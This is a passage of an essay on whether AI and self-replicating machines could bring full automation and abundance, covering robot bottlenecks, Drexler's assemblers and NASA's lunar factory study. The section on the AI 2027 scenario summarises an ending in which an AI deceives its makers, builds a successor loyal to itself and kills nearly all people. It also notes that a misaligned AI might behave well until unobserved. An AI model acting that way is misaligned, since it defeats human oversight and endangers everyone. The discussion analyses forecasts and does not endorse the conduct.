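If robots come before superintelligence, someone who thinks superintelligence is far away can still expect full automation sooner. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* assumes no new technologies and no superintelligence, and still concludes that machines could take over physical production completely. It argues that an AI able to do mental work could also control robots, and that engineers would find the necessary machinery fairly easy to build. Similarly, in *AI 2040* most Americans stop working years before superintelligence exists. People who want automation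 but fear superintelligence could therefore delay superintelligence without necessarily delaying automation by much.

The other large disagreement about dates is over how quickly anyone can build factories. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that most robot parts would not limit production. The main exception is the high-precision reducer, a gear unit that turns a motor's fast spin into slow, strong, exact movement. The supply of reducers currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, about 30 times present output.

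Altman's first million humanoids would take two years to build at that limit and about sixty at present output. Overall robot production has been doubling about every three years, and at that pace humanoid output would take about 15 years to reach the limit. Humanoid output may well grow faster than the average, and Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond. But it also expects output to stay near current trends until new factories open, so Altman's loop would probably start slowly, even if it sped up later.

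Kokotajlo and his colleagues respond to this problem by arguing that superintelligences would manage the whole conversion at once, tracking every delivery and instructing every worker, so factories would change over about five times as fast as American industry did in the Second World War. They cite a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the normal time, though they take it "with a massive grain of salt". Better management would help with late deliveries and idle workers, but less with a furnace that takes months to build or a test that has to run for a year.

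Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, distinguishes two kinds of bottleneck in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. Some, such as a shortage of computing power, slow the improvement of AI, while others, such as factory construction and regulation, slow its effect on the economy. Someone who takes only the second kind seriously can expect superintelligence soon and complete automation much later, with superintelligent AI possibly still needing human miners and electricians for years. Kokotajlo's July 2026 median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, and his group shortened its forecasts again in November, but readers can infer little from either forecast about when production could do without human miners.

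### What reverses the outcome

The two endings of *AI 2027* start from the same company and the same AI, and both include roughly the same robot factories. The committee votes 6–4 in both, to continue in one ending and to slow down in the other.

If it continues, the AI goes on deceiving its makers and designs a successor that is loyal to it. For a while people live very well. Most diseases can be cured, poverty has ended, and those who have lost their jobs collect a luxurious basic income. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean. In mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way. By then machines can do every step of production, including making more machines, so this ending seems to meet the definition of complete automation, though hardly anyone is left to use the products.

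If the committee slows down, researchers catch the AI lying, shut it down and build a more transparent one. People stay in charge, poverty disappears even in developing countries, and taxes from AI companies fund governments. This ending differs from the other only because researchers solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Both endings include abundance, so early abundance isn't evidence that the problem has been solved.

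The vote could save people only if the researchers then succeeded, which takes them about three months in the story, from October 2027 to January 2028. Kokotajlo no longer seems to find that likely, if he ever did. In the 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox present, he says that aligning superintelligence will "obviously" take more than three months and probably more than a year. He does not expect people to solve the problem in time. He puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the world adopted the group's recommended plan.

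Mechanize's founders don't share this fear. Mowshowitz quotes Erdil as saying "I just don't see the evidence for that" about the idea that superintelligent AIs will turn out misaligned. The disagreement is hard to settle because a capable AI with bad intentions might behave well until it no longer had to, which would make good behaviour now weaker evidence than it looks. That argument is reasonable, but it makes the fear hard to test, so it can't show on its own that AIs have bad intentions.

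In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, everyone has enough by 2029, but a "tiny circle" of people controls the AIs, and homes such as Manhattan penthouses become even harder for most people to afford. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the likely result of successful alignment as "technofeudalism", in which a few dozen technology owners and US officials hold power.

David Wood, who promised superabundance in 2019, has since made this danger one of his main themes. In *The Oligarch Control Problem*, a post of 23 December 2025, he still expects AI to make possible more than enough energy, food, housing and healthcare for everyone. But he warns that a few people will control systems close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can match or outperform nearly every individual at what they do. Once such systems can do almost all jobs better than people,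 he argues, most people will have no economic value and will depend on the owners' willingness to share.

Wood expects the owners to fear one another, though he does not assume that they are wicked. A new advance in AI might give one of them a brief advantage, and the others might strike first to prevent it. Owners in that position would put their own security ahead of everyone else's needs, whatever they had promised while gaining power. He sees no use in preaching at them and wants people to act before AGI arrives, because afterwards "leverage is gone".

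Wood's post is a set of bullet points, and he doesn't estimate how likely this is. One objection is that if machines produced so much, an owner could feed and house everyone with a small share of the output, and might do so just to keep the peace. His scenario requires the rivalry to absorb nearly all of that output. *AI 2027* suggests how it might, since both of its endings have the United States and China putting robots into weapons as well as factories. But an arms race between two governments is not quite the same as one between a handful of billionaires.

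In Chace's story, the owners lose to governments. One owner fights the new regulations in court and with a political campaign, but discovers that hardly anyone supports him except the people he pays. Two others hand over their companies voluntarily. Moravec similarly relied on voters to tax robot companies when he wrote in the 1990s. Both men assume that the state can still force a company to obey. That assumption fails if the company's AIs also run the police and the army, and *AI 2027* contains an appendix on this danger. Whether people get any of the abundance could therefore depend on what governments do before machines can replace soldiers as well as workers.

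*AI 2040* is the most specific about how the benefits would be shared. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that every citizen would receive a dividend linked to the growth of computing power. The dividend would start at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reach $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for extreme falls in prices. Several companies and countries would have equally good AI, and inspectors from each side would watch the other's data centres and economic zones. The arrangement depends on the two governments keeping the deal for years while they distrust each other. Altman has the same aims but states them much more vaguely. He wants researchers to solve alignment first, and then wants superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

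The plan also casts doubt on Musk's claim about money, because people in an economy full of robots would still compete for the right to make another. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a critique on the website LessWrong, the agreement caps the United States at 80 million robots in 2032, and a permit for one more costs about $200,000. The critic thinks even that price is too low.

Mechanize's essay and *AI 2040* both expect AI to take over nearly all work. Barnett and colleagues, writing for Mechanize, concede that governments can delay a technology, and Kokotajlo's group asks only for a delay in *AI 2040*. Even if automation is inevitable, the two groups still disagree about whether ten years of preparation would change how it turns out. The two endings of *AI 2027* give a reason to think it could.

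### Transhumanists and people who share their forecast

Of these authors, only Wood plainly presents his programme as transhumanist, and he put the word in the subtitle of *Sustainable Superabundance*. Kurzweil shares most transhumanist aims, but in *The Singularity Is Near* he preferred to call himself a "singularitarian".

The others forecast much the same things without using the label in these texts. Barnett and colleagues hope that full automation will let people "elevate our own cognition" and control their emotional states precisely, a hope any transhumanist could share. Altman writes that "the merge happens slowly" and that some people will probably "plug in" to computers through brain interfaces, while many others live much as they do now. Musk co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, but his prediction about work and money does not depend on them.

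Chace does not change human nature in his story, and its people worry about income first and meaning second. Kokotajlo and his colleagues raise human enhancement mainly as a problem for governments. One decision they leave for the years after 2029 is whether people may upload their brains and make as many copies of themselves as they like. The same prospect led Bostrom to warn that abundance might not last.

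## Whether physics allows a machine that makes almost anything

Every scenario so far, from Drexler's assemblers to Altman's humanoids, depends on machines that build more machines. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a complete copy of itself, which showed that such machines are logically possible. Drexler's proposal is harder to settle because he wanted machines to copy themselves molecule by molecule and to make almost everything else the same way. The chemist Richard Smalley thought that was impossible, while later critics have mostly doubted that anyone could get it to work.

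### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

A car factory is far more complicated than a car, so it is natural to suppose that machines can make only things simpler than themselves. Von Neumann's design is a counterexample. It has three working parts and a tape, as *From Idea to Reality* explains:

- a constructor, which reads the description of any machine from a tape and builds that machine
- a copier, which makes a second copy of any tape
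- a controller, which coordinates the other two

Suppose an engineer gives the machine a tape that describes a constructor, a copier and a controller. It then copies itself in four steps:

1. The controller switches on the constructor, which reads the tape and builds a second constructor, copier and controller.
2. The controller switches on the copier, which duplicates the tape without interpreting it.
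3. The controller puts the duplicate tape into the new machine.
4. The controller starts the new machine, which can now do the same.

The machine has to use the tape both as instructions to follow and as data to copy. If the constructor had to build the new tape from instructions, the tape would need to contain a description of itself, which would contain a description of that description, and so on without end. The copier avoids this by duplicating the tape without interpreting it, just as a photocopier can copy a page in any language.

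Von Neumann knew of simpler ways than this for a machine to copy itself, but according to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he wanted the logic that would allow machines to evolve. A change to the tape alters the next machine, and the copier passes the change on to all its descendants. This also makes the scheme useful for production. If an engineer adds the description of a bicycle to the tape, every machine in the line will build a bicycle as well as a copy of itself.

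Living cells do something very similar. They copy their DNA when they divide, and they translate it into the proteins that do the building. The biologist Sydney Brenner describes von Neumann's constructor, copier and control in a Web of Stories interview about the history of DNA.

Von Neumann worked out the details for an imaginary world, a grid of squares that change according to fixed rules. Pesavento, in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, describes a version in which the constructor sends signals into a field of blank squares to turn them into an inactive machine, then starts that machine with one more signal. Blank squares surround the constructor, so it never runs out of material. It needs no fuel, the rules never fail, and no square wears out.

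A real machine would need ore or chemicals, power, a way to get rid of heat, and a way to correct mistakes. Von Neumann's scheme doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine from real parts, or how long it would take to make a copy.

### Drexler's assembler

In a passage from *Engines of Creation* reproduced in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler describes an assembler as a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape and sends signals that move the arm and change the tool at its tip. Conveyors bring in small groups of atoms, and the arm moves each group into place on the unfinished product, where a chemical reaction bonds it. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and react when they collide by chance. The assembler instead causes reactions by positioning molecules mechanically, which Drexler calls *mechanosynthesis*.

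To support his estimate of the speed, he noted that a fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules per second. He also argued that because the arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, it could move back and forth about fifty million times as fast. A million movements per second would then be as slow for the arm as one movement a minute is for a person's.

A complete replicator would need several arms, tape readers, chemical processors and a simple computer. Drexler put the total at less than 150 million atoms and then assumed a billion, to be safe. At a million atoms per second, the sum is short:

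- One copy takes 1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.
- Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which is enough for 36 rounds of copying.
- The number of replicators doubles in each round, so one becomes 2³⁶, or about 68 billion.

If they were mostly carbon, those 68 billion replicators would weigh little more than a milligram. But Drexler calculated that as they kept doubling, they would weigh a ton in less than a day.

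The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out almost everything that slows real growth. It assumes that each machine has unlimited feedstock and energy, even in a crowd of billions, and that its arm never waits for a part or loses time to a mistake. It also assumes that no machine breaks down, waste heat escapes, and every copy starts work immediately. Drexler did leave a wide margin in the number of atoms, and he acknowledged that the bottle of chemicals would eventually run dry.

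Some of these assumptions matter much more than others. If half of all new copies failed to work, ten hours would still produce about two million replicators. If each copy took ten times as long, only three rounds of copying would finish in that time, for a total of eight replicators.

### The factory in Nanosystems

Drexler's proposal needed huge numbers of assemblers because a single one would be too slow to make anything large. Phoenix (2003) calculates in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that one assembler placing a million atoms per second would take more than a billion years to build one gram. The assemblers would also have to work together, since a billion of them floating separately in a bottle could not build a bicycle.

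In *Nanosystems* (1992), published six years after *Engines of Creation*, Drexler set out a design for a fixed factory. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* summarises it as a desktop machine weighing about a kilogram. It would take in a solution of small organic molecules and make about a kilogram of product an hour, in objects about 20 centimetres across. At that rate, a 1.5-kilogram bicycle frame would take an hour and a half, and it would come out in pieces because of the size limit.

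A device would first sort molecules and turn them the right way round. Mills would then repeat the same few reactions on moving belts to make blocks up to a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Robot arms would join these blocks into larger ones, and bigger arms would join those. The process would have ten stages, each with larger and slower machines than the last. Drexler compares this to building a car from a thousand parts, each of which smaller robots have built from a thousand smaller parts, and so on for ten levels, down to molecules.

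No single machine in this factory could copy itself. Each would do one job in a fixed place and rely on the others for parts and power, so none could escape and multiply. The whole factory would act as von Neumann's constructor. If it could make all its own parts, it could build a second factory in about an hour, so output could still grow exponentially without free-floating replicators. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, cites a 2004 paper in which Phoenix and Drexler argued for desktop factories over microscopic self-replicating machines.

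Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* still includes a small replicator, a floating "minimal" assembler of about 20 million atoms. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes it as able to tolerate one error in every 100 million operations. At that rate, if each operation added one atom, nearly a fifth of its copies would contain a mistake.

Drexler calculated that more advanced arms could have an error rate as low as one in 10¹⁵. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so placing them one at a time would still leave some 50 billion errors. The factory would have to discard bad blocks or make products that work despite their faults.

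Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, finds that the mathematics in *Nanosystems* works well enough "to be interesting", even if the machines would be slower and weaker than the book suggests. The review so far covers only the first five of the book's sixteen chapters, and the factory comes in chapter 14. Rintamaki wants the project to succeed and plans to do experiments for it, but remains sceptical that molecular machines will make large objects until someone demonstrates it.

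### What assemblers could not make

Drexler mostly avoided calling assemblers universal because he did not think they could build everything. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that the term "universal assembler" appears only in a section heading in *Engines of Creation* and nowhere in *Nanosystems*.

An assembler might fail to make something for several reasons. Some objects are stable once complete but would fall apart when half built, and others leave no room for the assembler's tool. Assemblers also only rearrange atoms and cannot turn carbon into titanium, so a titanium bicycle would still require titanium ore.

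Most of the detailed work concerns diamond and other stiff forms of carbon. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes the physicist Philip Moriarty, who calls Drexler's choice of material "careful and clever" but has never seen why the method should work for practically every other element. Even Rintamaki describes the factory as making "non-edible" products. A diamond bicycle is therefore a better test of the proposal than a loaf of bread, but machines that make every product would have to make both.

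### Smalley's fingers

Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules called fullerenes, attacked the idea in *Scientific American* in 2001. He thought that a machine would have to hold every atom involved in a reaction at once, a job that, as Foresight Institute quotes him, "would require magic fingers". Real fingers, he thought, would be too fat to fit into the space, because they would themselves consist of atoms, and too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger and not come off.

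*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the letters in which the two men debated whether such machines are possible. Drexler replied that he had never proposed the fingers for gripping individual atoms that Smalley objected to. An assembler would position whole reactive molecules, and the atoms inside them would stay in place because they are already bonded to their neighbours. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machines, also work without fingers.

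Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he argued that enzymes work only in water. He wrote that living things can't make steel, copper, aluminium, titanium or crystals of silicon, which modern technology depends on. Drexler answered that his factory would use conveyors and positioning devices instead of enzymes. These would bring the molecules together and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart.

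Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would certainly cause a reaction, but usually not the right one. He said he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Smalley's argument about fingers fails because Drexler's design doesn't use fingers. Moriarty, who has his own doubts about assemblers, also thinks Smalley misunderstood key aspects of the proposal. Researchers had already moved single atoms with microscope tips when Smalley made the argument. The argument about water is also weaker than it looks. The US National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) cites enzymes that work at temperatures and pressures outside the normal range for life, and describes ways of moving biological molecules out of the cell.

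The short list of reactions is a much better objection. Only calculation and experiment can determine which reactions work, and Drexler mostly referred Smalley to the calculations in *Nanosystems*. If a dozen reactions are reliable and all of them add carbon to diamond, a factory could make good bicycle frames but not copper wire. But Smalley went too far when he took Drexler's failure to provide "a working strategy" as a sign that the idea could not work, because people often lack a strategy for things that later turn out to be possible.

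### Heat, friction and surfaces

The British physicist Richard Jones made more specific objections in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004). He did not think Drexler's approach contradicted any physical law, but he considered it the approach "least likely to deliver results". Heat keeps molecules constantly moving, and small objects stick to whatever they touch. Cells use both effects. Their machines are soft, change shape and let random motion carry parts around, whereas Drexler's rigid gears would have to resist that motion.

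Physicists can calculate how much a machine's arm would shake. If *s* is the stiffness of the arm, *T* the absolute temperature and *k* Boltzmann's constant, the typical displacement of the tip in any one direction is

σ = √(*kT*/*s*)

At room temperature, thermal vibration typically displaces the tip of an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. If the arm misplaces an atom whenever its tip is more than 0.1 nanometres off, it would make about one error in a million attempts, and each copy of Drexler's billion-atom replicator would contain about a thousand errors. An arm twice as stiff would make only about one error in 270 billion attempts, so nearly every copy would be perfect. Drexler wanted to build with diamond because its stiffness would reduce these errors.

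Jones (2005), in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, accepts that *Nanosystems* handles this kind of calculation correctly and that the tip can stay within an atom's width of its target. He objects that the gears and mountings behind the tip would wobble too. The effective stiffness would then be lower than the arm's alone, and the example above shows how much even a factor of two could matter. A commenter in *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a LessWrong discussion, replies that microscopes have positioned their tips with atomic precision at room temperature for decades. This is true, but those tips belong to large, heavy instruments, so their precision is weak evidence about a long train of molecular gears.

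Jones also doubts that the parts would keep their shape. Designers assume that a gear will be stable if its bonds are not too distorted, but the outer atoms of some small diamond clusters rearrange into something like graphite. Freitas and Merkle (2008) replied to a later article by Jones that raised many of the same points. In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, they wrote that most tiny diamonds stay diamond if other atoms, such as hydrogen, cap the loose bonds at the surface. This suggests that compact crystals would be stable, but the gears and bearings in Drexler's designs have odd shapes and strained bonds, and Jones wanted quantum-mechanical calculations for those parts.

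Friction is a problem because a factory full of tiny machines has an enormous internal surface. Oil would not help, because a lubricant molecule at this scale would be like a piece of grit, according to MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*. Freitas and Merkle point out that two surfaces slide very easily if their atoms don't line up, as experimenters have observed. Jones had already agreed that clean diamond would have low friction, but he worried that even low friction might produce damaging heat in machines packed so closely together. He also noted that simulations had found much more friction than *Nanosystems* estimated.

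The factory would also have to let in raw materials while keeping out nearly every molecule of water and oxygen, which could react with the machinery and ruin it. Cells have selective pumps, but these let some wrong molecules through. In Jones's view, Drexler's sorting device and the motor were only rough sketches.

Jones's objections are stronger against medical robots than against factories. The LessWrong discussion quotes him as writing that if the devices worked only in the cold and in a vacuum, their economic importance would be "virtually nil". He was probably wrong, because chip makers already do much of their work in vacuum chambers and then ship the chips for use at room temperature. A robot that repairs cells, however, has to work inside a warm, wet body full of sticky proteins. Physics might therefore allow the cheap goods described in *Engines of Creation* but not the cell repair.

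### No known way to build the first one

Jones and Smalley were asking different questions. No amount of money or intelligence would help if assemblers violated a law of nature, but if the problem is that nobody knows how to build the first one, somebody might still find out.

The National Research Council report is the most useful official judgement on this question. In a 2003 law, the US Congress asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves, could be used in manufacturing. The committee found that it could be used to make materials and fairly simple devices. It also considered Drexler's kind of factory, which Congress had not asked about.

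The committee explained that self-assembly alone would not be enough for very complex products because it cannot correct errors. If a product has a thousand joins, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, only about 37% of the products will be error-free. With ten thousand joins, fewer than one in 20,000 will be error-free. Practical factories remove bad parts along the way and restrict how parts can move, as Drexler's would.

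The committee found that the technical arguments for Drexler's factory used accepted science but concerned machines that nobody could yet build. It did not say the factory was impossible. Theorists could calculate error rates, speeds and energy efficiency, but the committee did not think anyone could reliably predict what real systems would achieve. Showing that a structure would be stable "does not tell one how to build it". The committee favoured funding researchers who could link theoretical models to experiments.

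It compared this work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket and to studies of space elevators. Satellites followed Tsiolkovsky's paper within 55 years, but nobody has built a space elevator. Tsiolkovsky had one advantage over Drexler, since people had been firing simple rockets for centuries, while the nearest thing to an existing assembler is the ribosome.

Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, treat the ribosome as proof of principle for atomically precise manufacturing, but add that the technology may never be feasible. The ribosome does prove that molecular machines can follow instructions and build other molecular machines, though it makes proteins rather than diamond gears. In an interview in Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, Jones accepts biology as proof that advanced nanotechnology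 is possible, but not that scaling down mechanical engineering is the best way to achieve it.

The ribosome also illustrates why the first assembler would be hard to build. Cells need ribosomes to make the proteins that go into new ribosomes, and the ideal tool for building an assembler would likewise be another assembler. Von Neumann's scheme doesn't help because it begins with a finished machine.

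Engineers have proposed two ways to begin. Robert Freitas favours taking the microscopes that can already move atoms and improving them until they can build the first parts of a diamond machine. Drexler prefers to start with soft molecular machines that work in liquid, use them to gain some control over where reactions happen, and then use that control to build stiffer and better machines. Jones likes the beginning of Drexler's route, but he could not see how anyone would get from soft machines, which need water and constant motion, to hard ones, which need a vacuum and as little motion as possible.

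Jones had not changed his mind by 2014. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), he considered the transition "completely unclear" but could not rule it out on specific technical grounds. He also doubted that advanced nanotechnology could make most of the structures that physics permits.

Supporters and critics explain the slow progress differently. Freitas and Merkle wrote in 2008 that there had been "zero years" of intense research on diamond machinery, and that serious funding was only beginning. Jones told GiveWell that investors had put substantial money into both the hard and soft routes, including perhaps £1 billion into one kind of atom-moving microscope, and that progress was slow mainly because the science was difficult. Both could be right, since most of the people who bought those microscopes were not trying to build assemblers.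 Without a serious attempt, the lack of an assembler is only weak evidence that one can't exist, though it is better evidence against expecting one soon. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that wants to build Drexler's kind of factory, keeps a list of unsolved problems and calls it "almost certainly incomplete".

### What a superintelligence could change

A superintelligence could make the most difference where people have lacked time, money or ideas. Much of the research Jones asked for in 2005 consists of calculating whether a given gear is stable, how a complete mechanism shakes at room temperature, and where every atom in the motor goes. A superintelligence might do all of that quickly. It might also find a path from soft machines to hard ones, or design a molecular factory that resembles neither a cell nor a car plant.

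Superintelligence could not change the physical limits. At a given temperature and stiffness, an arm shakes by the same amount regardless of who designed it. An AI also could not add a reaction to Smalley's list, though it could discover which reactions are on it. If the list is long, superintelligence could bring assemblers decades closer, but otherwise it would only find out sooner than people would that the list is short.

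The AI would also have to test its designs. Jones complained that simulation had dominated the field for too long. Simulations of large molecular machines rely on approximations that can fail in the cases that matter, such as strained bonds and unusual surfaces. An AI could choose better experiments and run many at once, but each would still take time, and the first ones would need instruments built by people or ordinary robots.

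Most of today's scenarios don't depend on assemblers. Mines, smelters, chip plants and other factories together already supply the materials and equipment for new ones. Von Neumann's scheme applies to that whole system as well as to a single machine, except that people still do part of the constructor's work. No law of physics seems to prevent robots from taking over that part. It is harder to say how much of its own equipment such a system could make, and how long it would take to double.

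## How fast automated industry could copy itself

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team tried to work out how much of its own equipment an automated factory could make, and how long it would take to copy itself. The team put its imaginary factory on the Moon, where there are no workers and all equipment has to arrive by rocket. Researchers have since made similar calculations for all industry on Earth.

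### NASA's lunar factory

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a "seed" of about 100 tonnes that would unfold into a circular plant 120 metres across. Mining robots would dig soil from a ring around the plant. A chemical section would separate the minerals and extract the elements with acid. Furnaces and lasers would turn these into basalt, iron, aluminium and magnesium parts, which robots would assemble.

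| Part of the seed | Estimated mass in tonnes |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar-cell roof | 22 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 |
| Five paving robots, which melt soil into floor slabs | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Assembly robots, warehouse, vehicles and navigation beacons | 3.1–4.2 |
| Total | 63–146 |

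The team called these figures "only crude estimates", and the range for the chemical plant shows why. It assumed a replication time of one year as a trial figure, rather than calculating it, then estimated how much equipment a factory would need to make 100 tonnes of its own parts in that time. The study therefore shows that a factory copying itself in a year looked consistent with the technology of 1980, but not that a real factory would do so.

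If each factory copied itself without help from the others, there would be 512 factories after ten working years, including one year for setup. If all the factories worked together on each new copy, new machines could start work sooner, and the total would grow about 2.7-fold a year instead of doubling. Ten years would then give about 12,000 factories and more than a million tonnes of output a year. But in its growth table, the team counts each working year as two calendar years, presumably because solar-powered machines would stop during the two-week lunar night, so reaching that output would take twenty calendar years.

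A factory surrounded by its own copies also has no room to build another. Two participants calculated that hexagonal factories on flat ground could keep doubling for only about six generations, after which their number would grow with the square of time. The team thought that transport routes between the factories could postpone this slowdown.

Its forecast for Earth, where there are plenty of workers, was much more cautious. It called the removal of all human intervention from industry "highly unlikely" in the near term, and predicted that automation would go only as far as was profitable.

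### Closure and the last few percent

The hardest part of the design was *closure*, the share of its parts, materials, energy and information that a self-replicating system can supply itself. A lunar factory that made all its own parts but took instructions from controllers on Earth would lack closure in information. The factory must also make enough of each part, fast enough.

Suppose 5% of the mass of each new factory has to be imported. A 100-tonne factory that doubles every year needs 5 tonnes of imports in the first year, 10 in the second and 2,560 in the tenth. If the supplier can send only 5 tonnes a year, the factory can add only 100 tonnes a year, however large it becomes. After ten years it weighs 1,100 tonnes instead of 102,400.

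In general, if a system has closure *c* and can import at most *I* tonnes a year, it can build at most

*I* / (1 − *c*)

tonnes of new machinery a year. Raising closure from 95% to 99% would let the factory add 500 tonnes a year instead of 100, but the growth would still be linear. Wear makes things worse. If machines last ten years, the factory with 95% closure levels off at about 1,000 tonnes, because by then it needs all its imports for replacements.

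Engineers can raise closure by adding machines that make the missing parts, but those machines have parts of their own. If every 100 missing parts require 50 new ones, those require 25 more, and so on, the total approaches 200. If every missing part requires at least one new part, the list never ends. Earth's industry as a whole makes all its own machines, with people's help, but Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledge that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

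Materials raise the same problem. Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get every element in its own machinery. A simplified factory that used only 18 elements would need 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery, or 4,500 tonnes for a 100-tonne copy. One that used 84 elements, in the proportions American industry uses, would need 2,984 kilograms for each kilogram, or about 300,000 tonnes for the copy. In both cases, 14 kilograms of soil or less would supply 90% of each kilogram of machinery, so nearly all the extra soil would be dug for small amounts of rare elements.

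Earlier studies of ordinary manufacturing in space had estimated that 90–96% closure was achievable. The NASA team thought it might be cheaper to stop there and import the rest as "vitamin parts", such as ball bearings, precision instruments and microchips.

### Why chips are usually the missing part

A microchip weighs very little, but the equipment for making it is heavy and intricate. Lithography machines, which print the circuits, need extremely pure materials, dust-free buildings and chips. A small factory that made its own chips would have to use much of its capacity to copy the chip plant. Importing chips is far easier at first, but the imports have to grow exponentially along with the rest of the industry.

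Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues tried to get round this with a smaller first shipment, weighing 7.7 tonnes instead of 100. Their design, first published in 2012, appears in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016). The shipment would include five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which people on Earth would control.

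This equipment would build a cruder second generation, since it could not copy itself. The new machines would be about 2.5 times as heavy because the first metals would be poor, but each later generation would make better machines than the one before. The third generation would build 90% of the electronics on the Moon, the fourth 95%, the fifth 99% and the sixth all of them. In the cheapest version, rockets would deliver 12 tonnes over about twenty years, and the industry would end up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. If rockets delivered 41 tonnes, it could reach 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots.

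The growth rate depends mainly on how quickly the machines can produce their own weight. Eight printers, each making half a kilogram an hour and running 70% of the time, would produce about 25 tonnes a year, roughly three times the mass of the first shipment. But commercial printers at the time made only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour. Metzger and colleagues found that a generation could take ten years at that speed. They suggested printing moulds and casting most parts in metal, which should be much faster.

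The electronics are a bigger gap. Metzger and colleagues put the percentages into the model as targets and did not derive them from a design for a lunar chip plant. They expected that after another couple of decades of progress, robots on the Moon could make lithography machines as easily as people do on Earth. If so, the plan works, but it relies on that progress to solve much of what made the NASA design difficult.

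*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that another team, the engineer Gregory Chirikjian's group, proposed avoiding chips altogether by controlling lunar robots with relays and vacuum tubes, which are bulky but easy to make from lunar materials. These could control a simple digger but could not run the AI that today's scenarios rely on, which needs billions of tiny switches in a small space.

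Industry on Earth doesn't have to import chips from another planet, but without people it would still lack labour. In the scenarios of Altman and of Kokotajlo's group, AI and robots supply that labour.

### From supervised workers to robot factories

Once robots and factories build more robots and factories, output could grow faster and faster. In their research note "The Industrial Explosion" (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate a speed for each of three stages of this growth: AI-directed human labour, autonomous robot factories and nanotechnology.

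While people still do the physical work, AI would tell them how to do it better. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains:

- Workers become about 2 times as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- Firms become about 3 times as productive, because the best firms produce about 3 times the average.
- The number of manual workers doubles, as people who have lost office jobs move into factories and building sites.

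The product is 12, which they round to 10. They meant the figures to be rough, and because the factors are multiplied, the result is very sensitive to errors in them. If each gain were half as large, the factors would be 1.5, 2 and 1.5, and output would rise only 4.5-fold. The gains also overlap, since the best firms do better partly because they have the best workers and machines. A welder with perfect instructions can't weld ten times as many bicycle frames without ten times as much steel tube. Countries where most people already do manual work also don't have enough office workers to double the manual workforce.

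Davidson and Hadshar estimate an initial doubling time of about a year for the robot factories. They reach this estimate in two ways, both of which assume today's machines and plenty of cheap AI to run them.

One method estimates how long factories would take to reproduce themselves by comparing their value with their yearly output. In 2022, American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that output had been new equipment, matching the original stock would have taken 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about 2.1 years. This estimate is too optimistic because labour accounts for roughly half the cost of production, but autonomous factories could also produce more by running day and night. Davidson and Hadshar then assume that better management by AI would make production two to four times as fast, which reduces the time to a year or less.

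The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in about five months. But making robots on that schedule would soon require new factories, which are slow to build and would have to recover their cost in months instead of about ten years. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then halve it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's price.

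I would put less weight on the robot's earnings, as they do.

The earnings show that a robot is a good investment at today's wages, but they don't show that anyone can make the next one in that time. Wages would also fall as robots multiplied. Forethought's conclusion also changes from "on the order of a year" in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

### How a year could become a week

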